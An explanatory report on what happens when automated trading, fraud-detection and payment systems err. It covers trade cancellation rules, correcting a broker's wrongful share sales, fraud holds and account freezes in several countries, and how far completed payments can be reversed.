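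So about 0.3% of the mistaken basket was sold. The amount was this small partly because the algorithm sold slowly, a pace Citigroup had presumably chosen to get better prices. That gave the trader nearly 14 minutes to find the error, and an algorithm built to sell at once could have done far more damage in that time. Even so, a major index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

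The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The team that normally watched the firm's own algorithmic orders was on leave. The team covering for it saw prices falling and checked the newswires for the reason, but did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. A separate risk team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the orders had gone, and followed it up four hours later. The trader found the mistake by accident while checking a junior colleague's booking, and needed several attempts to cancel the order.

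Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket for about nine years. The same limit in London would have blocked the whole order before any of it reached the market. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, more in total than it lost on the trades.

### When stopping does harm

A good stop for a trading system often needs an exception for orders that reduce the firm's risk, preferably ones that a person enters. Citigroup's trader meant to place such an order, a hedge to offset the risk of a client deal. The deal had left the firm with a position of about $1.075 billion that would lose money if share prices fell. If a firm in that situation halts all its trading, it can't hedge, and a 1% fall in the market costs it nearly $11 million. Knight had a similar problem after its router stopped sending orders, because it still owned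 or owed billions of dollars of shares and their prices kept moving.

A bank that switches off a faulty fraud model has to decide what to do with payments in the meantime. Suppose it handles 200,000 payments a day, of which 40 are fraudulent, averaging £2,000 each. If it lets everything through, up to £80,000 a day goes to fraudsters. If it holds everything, wages and rent arrive late for thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Cruder rules that hold only large payments to new recipients would probably work better than either.

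With loans, the harm builds up more slowly. If a lender receives 600 applications a day and its staff can decide 80, a two-day shutdown leaves 1,040 people waiting, some of whom need the money for a house or a car. In the United States, the 30-day limit for notifying an applicant keeps running while the model is off.

Financial regulators' firmest requirements on fallbacks come from rules about keeping services running, which apply to any technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to plan for failures of the computer systems behind their important functions and to set target recovery times. In the UK, banks, insurers, payment firms and some others have had to show since 31 March 2025 that they can keep disruption to important services within limits they set themselves.

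Statements about AI in particular are vaguer and less demanding than the EU trading rules, which since 2018 have required firms to have another way of managing whatever a stopped algorithm leaves behind. The circuit breakers raised at the UK's AI Consortium this year would determine when to stop a system but not what replaces it. MAS's advice on suspending or replacing a supplier's AI helps only if the firm has a replacement. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans as one possible way of making a high-risk system robust.

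A firm can also meet the resilience rules with a poor fallback, because the rules measure whether the service is running. A lender might meet its recovery target by switching to a 2021 scorecard that wrongly refuses more applicants than the model it replaced. Knight's engineers went back to an earlier version that nobody had tested for years, and it made things worse. A firm can reduce this risk by running its fallback on a sample of current cases every month or so, without acting on the results, and comparing them with the live system's decisions.

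### Cancelling trades that have gone through

US markets have a procedure for cancelling executed trades, but it covers only "clearly erroneous" trades, those at a price so far from the market price that it must be a mistake.

A broker who wants a trade on the Nasdaq exchange cancelled must file a complaint within 30 minutes of the trade, according to Nasdaq's policy page, *Clearly Erroneous Filing*. The limit is 60 minutes in a few cases, such as when the order arrived through another market. An official then compares the price with a reference price, normally the price of the last sale before the disputed trade. The official usually decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before the market opens on the next trading day. If the official finds that the trade was clearly erroneous, it is void for both sides.

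The gap between the two prices has to reach a threshold that depends on how expensive the share is:

| Reference price | Before and after market hours | During market hours, for shares without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |

When the error involves between five and nineteen securities within five minutes, the threshold is 10%, and for twenty or more it is 30%.

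During market hours, most trades do not qualify for review. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each share's recent price and requires trading venues to prevent trades outside it. Once the bands were permanent, the exchanges had less need to cancel trades. Nasdaq gave this as a reason for narrowing its reviews, in a proposal published by the SEC (2022), and FINRA (2022), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, filed a matching change. Trades made in market hours can still be reviewed in a few situations, for example when the bands were unavailable or the trade took place during an official halt.

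Similar rules cover trades that brokers make away from the exchanges. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, its officers generally cancel these trades if an exchange has cancelled related ones. If several exchanges have related trades and any of them doesn't cancel its own, FINRA doesn't cancel the off-exchange trades either. A separate provision covers mistakes that last for days, such as a valuation based on wrong information about how many shares a company has issued. FINRA can void the whole series of trades, except those that have reached their settlement date, when shares and money are due to change hands.

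The thresholds limit cancellations because the other side of a trade may already have relied on it. Suppose a stock last sold for $40 a share and, before the market opens, a faulty program sells 10,000 shares to a dealer for $36 each. A minute later the dealer sells them to a pension fund for $36.10 each, expecting to make $1,000. Nasdaq can cancel the first sale because it is 10% below the reference price, but not the second, which is only 9.75% below. If Nasdaq cancels the first, the dealer still owes the fund 10,000 shares that it no longer has. Buying them at $40 would cost $39,000 more than the fund paid, although the dealer made no mistake.

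With thousands of trades, nobody can trace all these chains in time. FINRA and Nasdaq both accept that "immediate finality" may be necessary to keep the market orderly when an event involves many securities. The short deadline has a similar purpose. Nasdaq proposed its 30-minute limit in 2009 to provide "consistency and certainty" across markets, according to the SEC's (2009) notice.

This procedure can do little for a firm that has made an enormous mistake, as Knight found. Its orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six, where the price had moved by at least 30%. Other traders had dealt with Knight at prices that were unusual but not absurd, and most of those trades stood.

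The procedure also applies only to trades made at a bad price. If an AI agent sells the wrong company's shares, sells a hundred times too many, or sells for a customer who never asked it to, the trade will stand as long as the price was normal. Only the exchange's members and people associated with them can file a complaint, so the customer can't file one herself.

In Europe, the MiFID II financial markets directive requires exchanges to be able to cancel or correct transactions in exceptional cases, and each exchange sets its own procedure. The UK version of Regulation 2017/584 requires trading venues to be able to cancel or revoke transactions when their own trading functions malfunction. Neither law gives a firm an automatic right to have trades cancelled because of its own error.

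Longer trading hours will make a half-hour deadline harder to meet. The SEC approved a night session on Nasdaq in April 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter says the clearly erroneous rules will apply to it unchanged, and that the exchange must make a further filing before the session starts. The LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a proposal from the exchanges and FINRA, gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start of overnight trading. It would limit prices to 20% above or below the day's reference prices, with a minimum of $3 either way for shares priced at $1 or more. A $5 share could therefore trade at anything from $2 to $8. If a broker's software bought at $7.90 at 2 a.m., the broker would need someone available to complain by 2:30 a.m.

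### When a broker wrongly sells a customer's shares

Most wrongful sales happen at the market price, so the exchange won't cancel them and the broker has to correct them with new trades.

Suppose a UK customer borrows from her broker against 100 shares and then repays the loan. The broker's system fails to record the repayment and sells the shares at £40 each. The buyer paid a fair price and keeps the shares, so the customer is left with £4,000 in her account instead.

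If the price has risen to £55 when the broker discovers the mistake, 100 replacement shares cost £5,500. The £4,000 from the sale would buy only 72, so the broker should add the other £1,500. It should also pay the 0.5% stamp duty on the purchase (£27.50), any dealing charge and any dividend the customer missed.

The broker does best to buy the shares back as soon as it confirms the error and sort out the paperwork later. If the share price is £45 when it confirms the error and rises to £55 during the three weeks it takes to approve the purchase, the delay costs it another £1,000. The customer may have to act too, because courts expect people to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. But at £45 she would need £500 of her own money to replace all the shares, which she may not have.

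Now suppose the price has fallen to £35. The replacement shares cost £3,500, which leaves £500 of the proceeds, or £482.50 if the stamp duty is paid from them. Strictly, restoring the customer's position means giving her 100 shares and nothing more. A broker might argue that it should keep the surplus because it also bears the loss when the price rises, and some firms do offset gains and losses from mistakes in an internal error account.

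The customer has the better claim to the surplus, at least under English law, which does not generally let an agent keep an unauthorised profit from a client's property. The shares and the proceeds were hers. Letting brokers keep the surplus would also reward them for waiting whenever the price was falling.

She may not want the shares back at £35. A person can accept something her agent did without authority, so she could treat the sale as valid and keep the £4,000. She can't reasonably wait six months to see where the price goes before she chooses, since she could then pick whichever option had turned out better, at the broker's expense. A fair broker would tell her about the mistake at once, set out both options in pounds and give her a few days to answer.

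Tax can complicate the correction. Suppose she paid £25 a share, so the sale at £40 makes a gain of £1,500. UK rules match a sale with any purchase of the same shares by the same person in the following 30 days. If the broker buys the shares back for her within that time at £55, she has a loss of £1,500 for tax purposes (£4,000 minus £5,500). If it buys them back at £35, she has a gain of £500. In both cases the replacement shares keep the original cost of £25, so her tax position afterwards is close to what it was.

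If the broker takes longer than 30 days, the full £1,500 gain counts. At a rate of 24%, with her tax-free allowance already used, she owes £360. Part of that is tax she is paying early, because replacement shares that cost £55 will produce a smaller gain when she sells them. But she had not planned to sell this year, and perhaps not at all, so the broker should cover whatever the early bill costs her. The £1,500 from the broker may also have tax consequences, and it is not always clear whether a sale she never authorised counts as hers for tax. The broker can at least give her a dated record of both trades and pay for an hour of an accountant's time.

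## When can a payment or account be put on hold, and whom does the hold harm?

A broker can usually replace shares it has sold by mistake, though this costs money. A bank often can't recover a customer's money once it has sent it to a fraudster, so it tries to stop the payment before it leaves. But if the bank holds a genuine payment, an innocent customer can't use her own money, and the law may forbid the bank from telling her why.

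### From instruction to release

Suppose a customer uses her bank's app to send £6,000 to a builder she has never paid. The bank checks that the phone and passcode are hers, that the name she typed matches the builder's account, and that she has enough money. These checks are good at stopping a thief who has stolen her phone. They do much less to stop *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money herself, because the real customer passes the checks.

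The bank's fraud model then scores the payment. It might consider the amount, the time of day, how long the builder's account has existed and whether she has just raised her payment limit. Under the bank's rules, a payment that scores below one threshold leaves at once. If the score is above that threshold, the app might show a warning or ask what the payment is for. If it is above a second, higher threshold, the bank holds the payment for staff to check, or refuses it.

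An instant payment reaches the builder's bank within seconds of its release. That bank can run its own model and hold the money before the builder can spend it. Either bank can also freeze a customer's whole account, which blocks payments for rent and groceries as well as the payment that looked suspicious.

### Most held payments are genuine

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. The bank therefore holds 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 genuine ones (0.5% of 999,000). Only about 14% of the held payments are fraudulent, and the other 200 fraudulent payments go through.

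The model is better than this makes it sound, since it correctly clears 99.5% of genuine payments. But there are 999 genuine payments for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate produces a lot of wrongly held payments. Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Assumption changed | Fraudulent payments held | Genuine payments held | Share of holds that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
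| None | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| The model catches every fraud | 1,000 | 4,995 | 17% |
| The model wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| Only 0.01% of payments are fraudulent | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Cutting false alarms triples the share of holds that are correct, but catching every fraud barely changes it. The last row shows that if a bank tests its model on a sample with unusually many frauds, the model will look far more accurate than it is on ordinary payments.

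A second check can reduce the number of genuine payments wrongly held. If an employee looks at each held payment and quickly clears nine out of ten genuine ones without releasing any frauds, about 500 genuine payments are still held alongside the 800 fraudulent ones, so 62% of the remaining holds are correct. Asking the customer to confirm the payment by text would work less well, because fraudsters tell their victims to say yes.

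Few banks publish their false-alarm rates, but the available figures suggest the example is realistic. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cited estimates that only one in five flagged card payments was fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had had a valid payment declined in the past year. The researchers tested a machine-learning model on 1.85 million transactions from a large multinational bank, and it produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system.

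Teradata, a software company, reported in a 2017 case study that Danske Bank's older rule-based system produced 1,200 false alarms a day, and that 99.5% of the cases the bank investigated were not fraud. Teradata was selling the replacement, so it had a reason to make the old system look bad. Still, the last row of the table shows that a fairly accurate model can do almost as badly when fraud is rare.

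### The UK lets banks wait four business days

UK payment law normally gives a bank until the end of the next business day to deliver an ordinary sterling payment, though most arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to take up to 72 hours more if it suspects fraud, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) gives the limit as the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. If a customer pays her builder on Friday afternoon, the money might therefore not arrive until the end of the following Thursday.

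The bank itself decides whether to hold a payment, without asking a court or the police. It must have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody other than the payer has committed fraud or acted dishonestly, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. The suspicion must be based on objective facts. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, because even people with regular habits sometimes buy a car or pay a builder.

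The FCA's draft guidance included a list of risk factors. Most firms and groups that commented on the list wanted it changed or removed, partly because banks might start delaying every payment that matched it. Others wanted to keep it as a protection for genuine payments. The FCA removed the list, which leaves more of the decision to each bank's judgement and probably to its fraud model.

It is unclear whether a high score alone gives a bank reasonable grounds. In the worked example, a flagged payment is about 138 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment, so suspecting it is certainly more than speculation, but it is still six times as likely to be genuine as fraudulent. The FCA allows banks to take such technology into account but does not specify a percentage.

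A bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and must send the payment as soon as it has established that it should. Holding all 5,795 flagged payments until the fourth day and then releasing most of them would break that rule.

By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful or the bank has come to suspect her too. The FCA thinks the bank will probably need to let her talk to a person in real time. Her £6,000 stays in her account and earns any interest due, but she can't spend it.

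The customer can't insist on payment while the bank is properly using the delay. When the delay ends, the bank must send the money or refuse the order, and the delay gives it no new grounds to refuse. The bank may also try to talk her out of paying. Some firms told the FCA that this can be necessary because a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank.

If the delay makes the customer late with a payment, the bank must cover the interest and charges that directly result, including a late fee from another company, even if its suspicion was reasonable. This rule does not cover wider losses, such as a missed investment, so it would not cover the house buyer's lost purchase.

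The power covers payments in sterling within the UK that the payer initiates, so it excludes ordinary card purchases. It doesn't cover incoming payments, such as the £30,000 that led to the house buyer's freeze. Larger businesses can agree with their banks to opt out of the power. A bank must normally make incoming money available at once, but the FCA says the bank is not liable for a delay if releasing the money would break money-laundering or terrorist-financing law, or if the officer responsible for those decisions can't yet tell whether it would, for reasons outside the bank's control. The four-day limit doesn't apply to these delays, but the bank is expected to act as quickly as practicable.

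### The EU plans to make suspension a duty

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. If the regulation is then published early in 2027, the main fraud rules should apply between November 2028 and January 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*.

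Under the Council of the EU's April compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a bank *must* suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. As in the UK, the payment being unusual isn't enough on its own. If the bank has such reasons and pays anyway, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently, and the bank has to prove that it followed the rule.

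The bank has less time than in the UK. For an ordinary transfer, it must try to reach the customer and decide by the end of the next business day. For an instant transfer, it must notify her of any refusal within ten seconds of receiving the order. No employee can examine a payment in ten seconds, so software will have to decide whether to send or refuse it, and any human review will come afterwards.

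A bank must generally carry out a payment that meets the terms of the customer's contract, but she can't force it to do so while it has good reasons for suspicion. If the bank refuses, it must normally give specific reasons and explain any procedure for correcting the decision. It can't charge her for a refusal based on suspected fraud.

The bank receiving the money can also send it back if it has justified suspicions, and must send it back if the evidence of fraud is "clear and incontrovertible". If a bank blocks a card or other means of payment, the Council of the EU text requires it to reassess the block within two business days. The bank must also offer free human support, at least in business hours, to customers who want the block lifted.

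Another provision delays changes that fraudsters often need. If a customer raises her spending limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours, and a newly activated banking app has the same delay. She can opt out, but the opt-out must also wait out the current delay, so a fraudster on the phone can't avoid the delay by telling her to turn it off.

### Singapore's police can override the customer

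In Singapore, the police can stop a person from sending her own money to a scammer even if she still wants to. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect on 1 July 2025, allows an officer to issue a restriction order to a bank if the officer reasonably believes that she will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow for a scammer's benefit (Rajah & Tann Asia, *Protection from Scams Act in Force from 1 July 2025*). The officer assesses each case, so the decision is not automated.

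Such an order suspends her accounts, cash-machine access and credit, though she can still withdraw money for daily living, according to Dawn's *Singapore anti scam law allows police to seize bank accounts* (2025). China Daily (2025) reported that the police have to approve access to money for expenses and bills case by case, and may issue an order only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince her have failed.

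An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each, for a total of 180 days. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* says the police can cancel it early if the person under the order is no longer at risk. That person or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order remains in force during the appeal. It would be better for someone outside the police to hear the appeal, because the police made the original decision and the order can stop a person from using their own savings for six months.

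### India proposes an hour for everyone

In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, proposed delaying some payments whether or not they look suspicious. Account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees (about $108) would wait an hour, according to Reuters' *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises* (2026). Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* adds that the delay would apply to payments to new recipients and that the sender could cancel during the hour. Electronic Payments International reported that payments to merchants would be exempt. The RBI invited comments on the proposals until 8 May.

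The threshold would probably not affect most payments. The RBI's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) reports that the number of digital payments grew 38-fold over a decade while their total value more than tripled, so the average payment fell to roughly a tenth of its earlier value.

The average reported fraud is much larger than the 10,000-rupee threshold for the one-hour payment delay proposed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* gives 2.8 million reported authorised push payment (APP) frauds in 2025 and losses of over 229 billion rupees, or about 82,000 rupees each. The RBI also suggested that a trusted person might have to approve payments above 50,000 rupees for vulnerable customers, such as people aged 70 or over.

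A fixed delay avoids false accusations because it treats every new recipient alike. It also delays every genuine payment that meets the conditions, whereas a good fraud model delays only a small share of them. An hour's delay is a minor nuisance for someone paying a deposit on a flat next month, but it is more serious for someone who must pay a hospital before it will admit her father.

### When the whole account is frozen

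A fraud hold protects the payer from someone else, but a freeze under anti-money-laundering law often starts from suspicion of the customer or of money that has reached her account. The customer has far fewer rights under such a freeze than under a fraud hold.

In the UK, a bank that suspects money is the proceeds of crime can commit an offence under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 by moving it. To protect itself, the bank can report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency (NCA) and ask for consent to move the money. It usually blocks the account while it waits. The NCA has seven working days to reply, and if it does not refuse in that time, the bank may treat consent as given. If the NCA refuses, the bank must wait up to another 31 days while investigators decide what to do. Since 2017, a court has been able to extend this second wait by up to 186 days in total.

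These periods add up to more than seven months, and they begin only when the bank makes its request. The law sets no fixed time limit on the bank's own enquiries before then. If investigators find enough evidence, a magistrates' court can also make an account freezing order, usually for up to two years. The customer can ask the court to lift or change that order, or to release money for living expenses.

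A bank can hold a payment on a slight suspicion. In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank* (2006), the Court of Appeal refused to make a bank carry out a company's payment, accepting that a genuine suspicion was enough even if the bank did not show reasonable grounds for it. The court regarded the interference with the customer's business as limited because the statutory wait was then at most seven working days plus 31 days. The extensions added in 2017 make that reasoning less persuasive.

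### Why the bank can't explain

A bank that tells a customer it has reported her can commit the offence of *tipping off*, which carries up to two years in prison. The ban applies if telling her is likely to prejudice an investigation. It exists because a money launderer who learns about a report can warn his associates, empty his other accounts and destroy records within a day.

The same silence makes it hard for an innocent customer to challenge the freeze. If the bank tells the house buyer only that her account is "under review", she has to guess what it needs, and might send payslips instead of proof of where the deposit came from. She could send a savings statement within ten minutes if she knew that the £30,000 looked suspicious. The employee who answers the phone may not know the reason either, since banks often keep it from front-line staff.

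Under the ban, a bank can still tell the customer that she can't use the account, and it can often ask where some money came from without mentioning a report. A cautious bank may say less than the law allows, because its employees risk prosecution if they say too much but only a complaint if they say too little.

A customer can ask for a human to review an automated freeze, but she can't respond to evidence she hasn't seen. UK data-protection law lets the bank withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, can look at the bank's evidence in confidence. This gives her an independent check on the bank, though she may never learn what the evidence was.

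The ombudsman is also too slow to help with a mortgage payment that is due soon. A bank normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about payment services, and eight weeks for most others, before the customer can go to the ombudsman. If the ombudsman upholds her complaint, it can award her financial losses and a sum for distress, typically £300 to £750 when a mistake causes considerable upset over weeks or months.

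### What wrongful holds have cost customers

The largest documented case of wrongful freezes came from an automated filter that the US bank Wells Fargo used to detect fraudulent deposits. In a December 2022 settlement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that the filter was faulty and that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because of it. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The CFPB also found that the bank could have dealt with suspected deposits in ways that would not have harmed customers.

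Bank of America's mistake affected people with little money to fall back on. During the pandemic, it ran prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits for several US states. In autumn 2020, it replaced proper fraud investigations with a filter that automatically froze cards that matched a simple set of warning signs. In July 2022, the CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it a total of $225 million over its handling of the cards. The filter was a crude set of rules rather than AI, but a more sophisticated model connected to the same automatic freeze could do the same harm.

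HSBC's private bank won the most expensive British case over delayed payments. In 2006 it delayed several transfers for a businessman, Jayesh Shah, while it reported suspicions that its staff had formed. One of the payments was for a former employee in Zimbabwe. Shah said that the man told the authorities there about the delay and that they froze and seized Shah's investments. He put his losses at more than $300 million. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2012 because the bank's staff had genuinely suspected money laundering. A customer can therefore suffer a large loss from a hold and receive no compensation if the suspicion behind it was genuine.

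### Delay or speed

The best argument for delay is that APP fraud works by keeping the victim under pressure. The British minister who announced the 2024 rules said they would give banks time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted APP losses of about £451 million in 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the loss a delay would prevent.

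How long a hold should last depends on the fraud. Someone frightened by a caller into moving her savings may realise what is happening within an hour of hanging up, so she needs only a short hold. Someone who has spent eight months in a romance scam probably won't realise that quickly, and even four business days may not be enough. Singapore's 30-day orders make more sense for this second victim.

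Most customers whose payments are delayed are innocent, and the delay also harms the people they were trying to pay. Respondents told the FCA that when a customer pays for a purchase directly from a bank account and the payment is held, the shop may assume that the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, and then receive the money days later.

In the worked example, suppose frauds average £2,000 and every hold on a fraud prevents the loss. The bank then protects £1.6 million by inconveniencing 4,995 genuine customers, or about £320 for each of them. That seems reasonable if most of them lose half an hour, but the average doesn't show the much greater harm to the few who lose a house or a week's wages. Those customers receive none of the £1.6 million.

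The bank's own costs and gains favour holding more strongly. If it would have to refund every fraud in full, holding a flagged payment saves it £276 on average. If each check costs it £10, it gains from holding payments when at least one in 200 is fraudulent, because customers bear most of the cost of the other 199 holds. UK law makes the bank pay only for interest and charges, and the EU's planned rule will make it bear the fraud loss if it fails to suspend a payment when it should. Both rules give banks good reason to hold too many payments. The FCA expects banks to record how long they delay payments and how many they later complete. Publishing those figures would at least let customers see which banks hold too many genuine payments.

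A bank can often reduce the harm by holding less money. Since a 2023 law change, a UK bank that suspects part of the money in an account can generally let the customer use the rest, provided it keeps back at least the suspect amount. If the house buyer had £2,000 in her account besides the £30,000 deposit, the bank could have held the £30,000 and still paid her £1,150 mortgage instalment on Monday afternoon.

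## Can a completed payment be taken back?

A hold works only before the money leaves. Once a bank has sent a payment, the customer can rarely cancel it on her own, and her options depend mostly on how she paid. She has months to dispute a card charge, but after an instant transfer she may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

### From authorisation to finality

A payment goes through several steps, although a banking app usually shows only one. In *authorisation*, the customer agrees to the payment and her bank confirms that it will honour the payment. In *clearing*, the banks exchange the details and work out what they owe each other. In *settlement*, they pay, usually by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. Neither side can revoke a payment once it is final, which may happen before the banks settle.

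Suppose a woman buys a pair of shoes for £90 by card on Saturday. Her bank authorises the payment in a second or two and reduces her available balance, but the banks don't settle until Monday or Tuesday. If the shop cancels the sale on Saturday afternoon, it can drop the authorisation and no money will have moved. If it cancels on Thursday, it has to send her a refund, known as a compensating transaction.

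In the UK's instant system, Faster Payments, the recipient can spend the money before the banks settle with each other. The banks settle three times each business day, paying only the net difference. If Bank A's customers have sent £5 million to Bank B's customers and received £4.6 million from them, Bank A pays £400,000. Large-value systems such as the Bank of England's CHAPS and the US Federal Reserve's Fedwire settle each payment individually, as does FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant system.

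### Why the law protects finality

The main reason is that banks fail. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt after other banks had paid it Deutsche marks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. Some countries also had "zero-hour" rules, which treated a failed bank as insolvent from midnight at the start of the day it failed. A liquidator could then reclaim payments the bank had made that morning, when everyone thought it was sound.

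Suppose a bank pays ten other banks a total of £200 million in the morning and fails that afternoon. The ten banks have already used the money to make their own payments. If the liquidator can take it back, they have to find £200 million by the evening, and one of them may fail too.

The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 limits when payments can be undone in payment systems that member states designate. Payment orders that enter such a system before insolvency proceedings open remain binding. Each system's rules also set a moment from which neither a participating bank nor anyone else can revoke an order. The UK has had equivalent regulations since 1999.

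But a recipient may have to return money even when the payment is final within the payment system. The directive's preamble says that people may still claim money back after a fraud or a technical error, as long as this does not revoke the original order or undo the banks' net settlement. The recipient instead repays the money with a new payment, either by agreement or under a court order.

### How payment systems differ

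The table below draws on the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, the Visa and Mastercard chargeback rules and the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee. The euro rows follow the European Payments Council's rulebooks. The US rows follow federal regulations, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (for wire transfers) and the rules of Nacha, which governs the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network used for wages and bills.

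| Payment | Payer can cancel until | Who can reverse it afterwards | Grounds | Recipient's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card (UK) | She agrees to the shop's charge | Her bank, by chargeback, usually within 120 days | Fraud, double charging, missing or faulty goods | Not needed, but the shop can contest it |
| Direct Debit (UK) | End of the business day before collection | Her bank, with no fixed deadline | Error by the collecting organisation or a bank | Not needed |
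| Euro direct debit (consumer scheme) | End of the business day before collection | Her bank, within 8 weeks, or 13 months if she never authorised it | None needed in the first 8 weeks | Not needed |
| US ACH, money sent | Her bank passes it to the network | The sender or its bank, within 5 banking days of settlement | Duplicate, or wrong person, amount or date | Not needed, but the reversal fails if the account is empty |
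| US ACH, money collected from a consumer | 3 business days before a scheduled recurring payment | Her bank, normally within 60 days | She did not authorise it | Not needed |
| Faster Payments (UK) | Her bank receives the order | Nobody by right; her bank can ask for the money back | Mistake or fraud | Generally needed |
| SEPA Instant (euro) | Her bank receives the order | Nobody by right; her bank can request a recall | Duplicates and technical faults (10 business days); fraud or wrong details (13 months) | Generally needed |
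| FedNow (US) | Her bank sends it | Nobody by right; her bank can request a return | Mistake or fraud | Generally needed |
| Large-value wire (Fedwire) | Her bank accepts the order | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | Unauthorised order, duplicate, wrong recipient or excess amount | The bank usually asks for it |
| Bitcoin | The network confirms it | Nobody | None | Needed, since only the recipient can send the coins back |

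The payer has the strongest rights when the recipient collects the money. She gives a gym or an insurer permission to take money from her account, so she needs protection if it takes too much. Suppose an insurer's billing software collects £640 instead of £64 by Direct Debit. The customer can call her bank and get an immediate refund, which the bank reclaims from the insurer, though she still owes the £64.

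When the payer sends the money herself, the rules treat her as having checked the details and allow the recipient to rely on the payment. This makes instant transfers attractive to fraudsters, who would rather persuade a victim to send £5,000 than charge her card. For the same reason, an automated system that sends money needs stronger checks beforehand than one that collects it.

### Reversal, return and reimbursement

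A reversal or return undoes a completed payment, while a reimbursement compensates the customer and leaves the payment in place. Suppose a customer sends £3,000 to the wrong person and has £3,000 back in her account a week later. Her bank might have reversed the payment under the system's rules, as it could with a card charge. The recipient might have agreed to return the money. Or the bank might have reimbursed her from its own funds while the recipient kept the £3,000. Her balance is the same in all three cases, but in the last one the bank has lost £3,000.

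Banks often use the word "recall" for what is only a request to return the money. If a UK customer types the wrong account number, her bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the recipient's bank must cooperate. But if the recipient refuses, her bank can't simply take it back. If she asks in writing, her bank must give her the information she needs to make a legal claim, though a claim may cost more than a small payment is worth.

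The customer is much better off if the bank made the mistake. Suppose a bank's software sends her £900 rent payment twice. She authorised only one payment, so if she reports the other within 13 months, UK law generally requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank can then ask the landlord for the £900, but if he has disappeared, the bank bears the loss.

### Reimbursing fraud victims in the UK

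The hardest cases used to be authorised push payment (APP) frauds. The victim had authorised the payment, so the rule for unauthorised payments didn't apply. Many banks relied on a voluntary code. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* mentions earlier concerns that this made refunds a "lottery".

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The requirement covers payments within the UK through Faster Payments and CHAPS, up to £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. Victims have 13 months from the last payment to claim. Their bank should normally refund them within five business days, though it can pause this time limit while it gathers information.

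A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. It can't refuse a vulnerable customer for negligence if her vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rules also don't cover ordinary disputes with a seller, such as a complaint that a builder did the job badly.

A February report by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) explains that a fraud victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund. Suppose a customer sends £6,000 to a fraudster posing as her builder. Her bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so it refunds at least £5,900 and collects £2,950 from the receiving bank. The fraudster still has the £6,000. If the receiving bank finds some of it in his account, it can send that back, which reduces the two banks' losses.

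Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a financial reason to look for accounts that criminals use. It had little reason to do so when the victim or her own bank bore the loss. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, suggests that the split might also be a model for fraud involving payments that AI agents start, although regulators have not given guidance on this.

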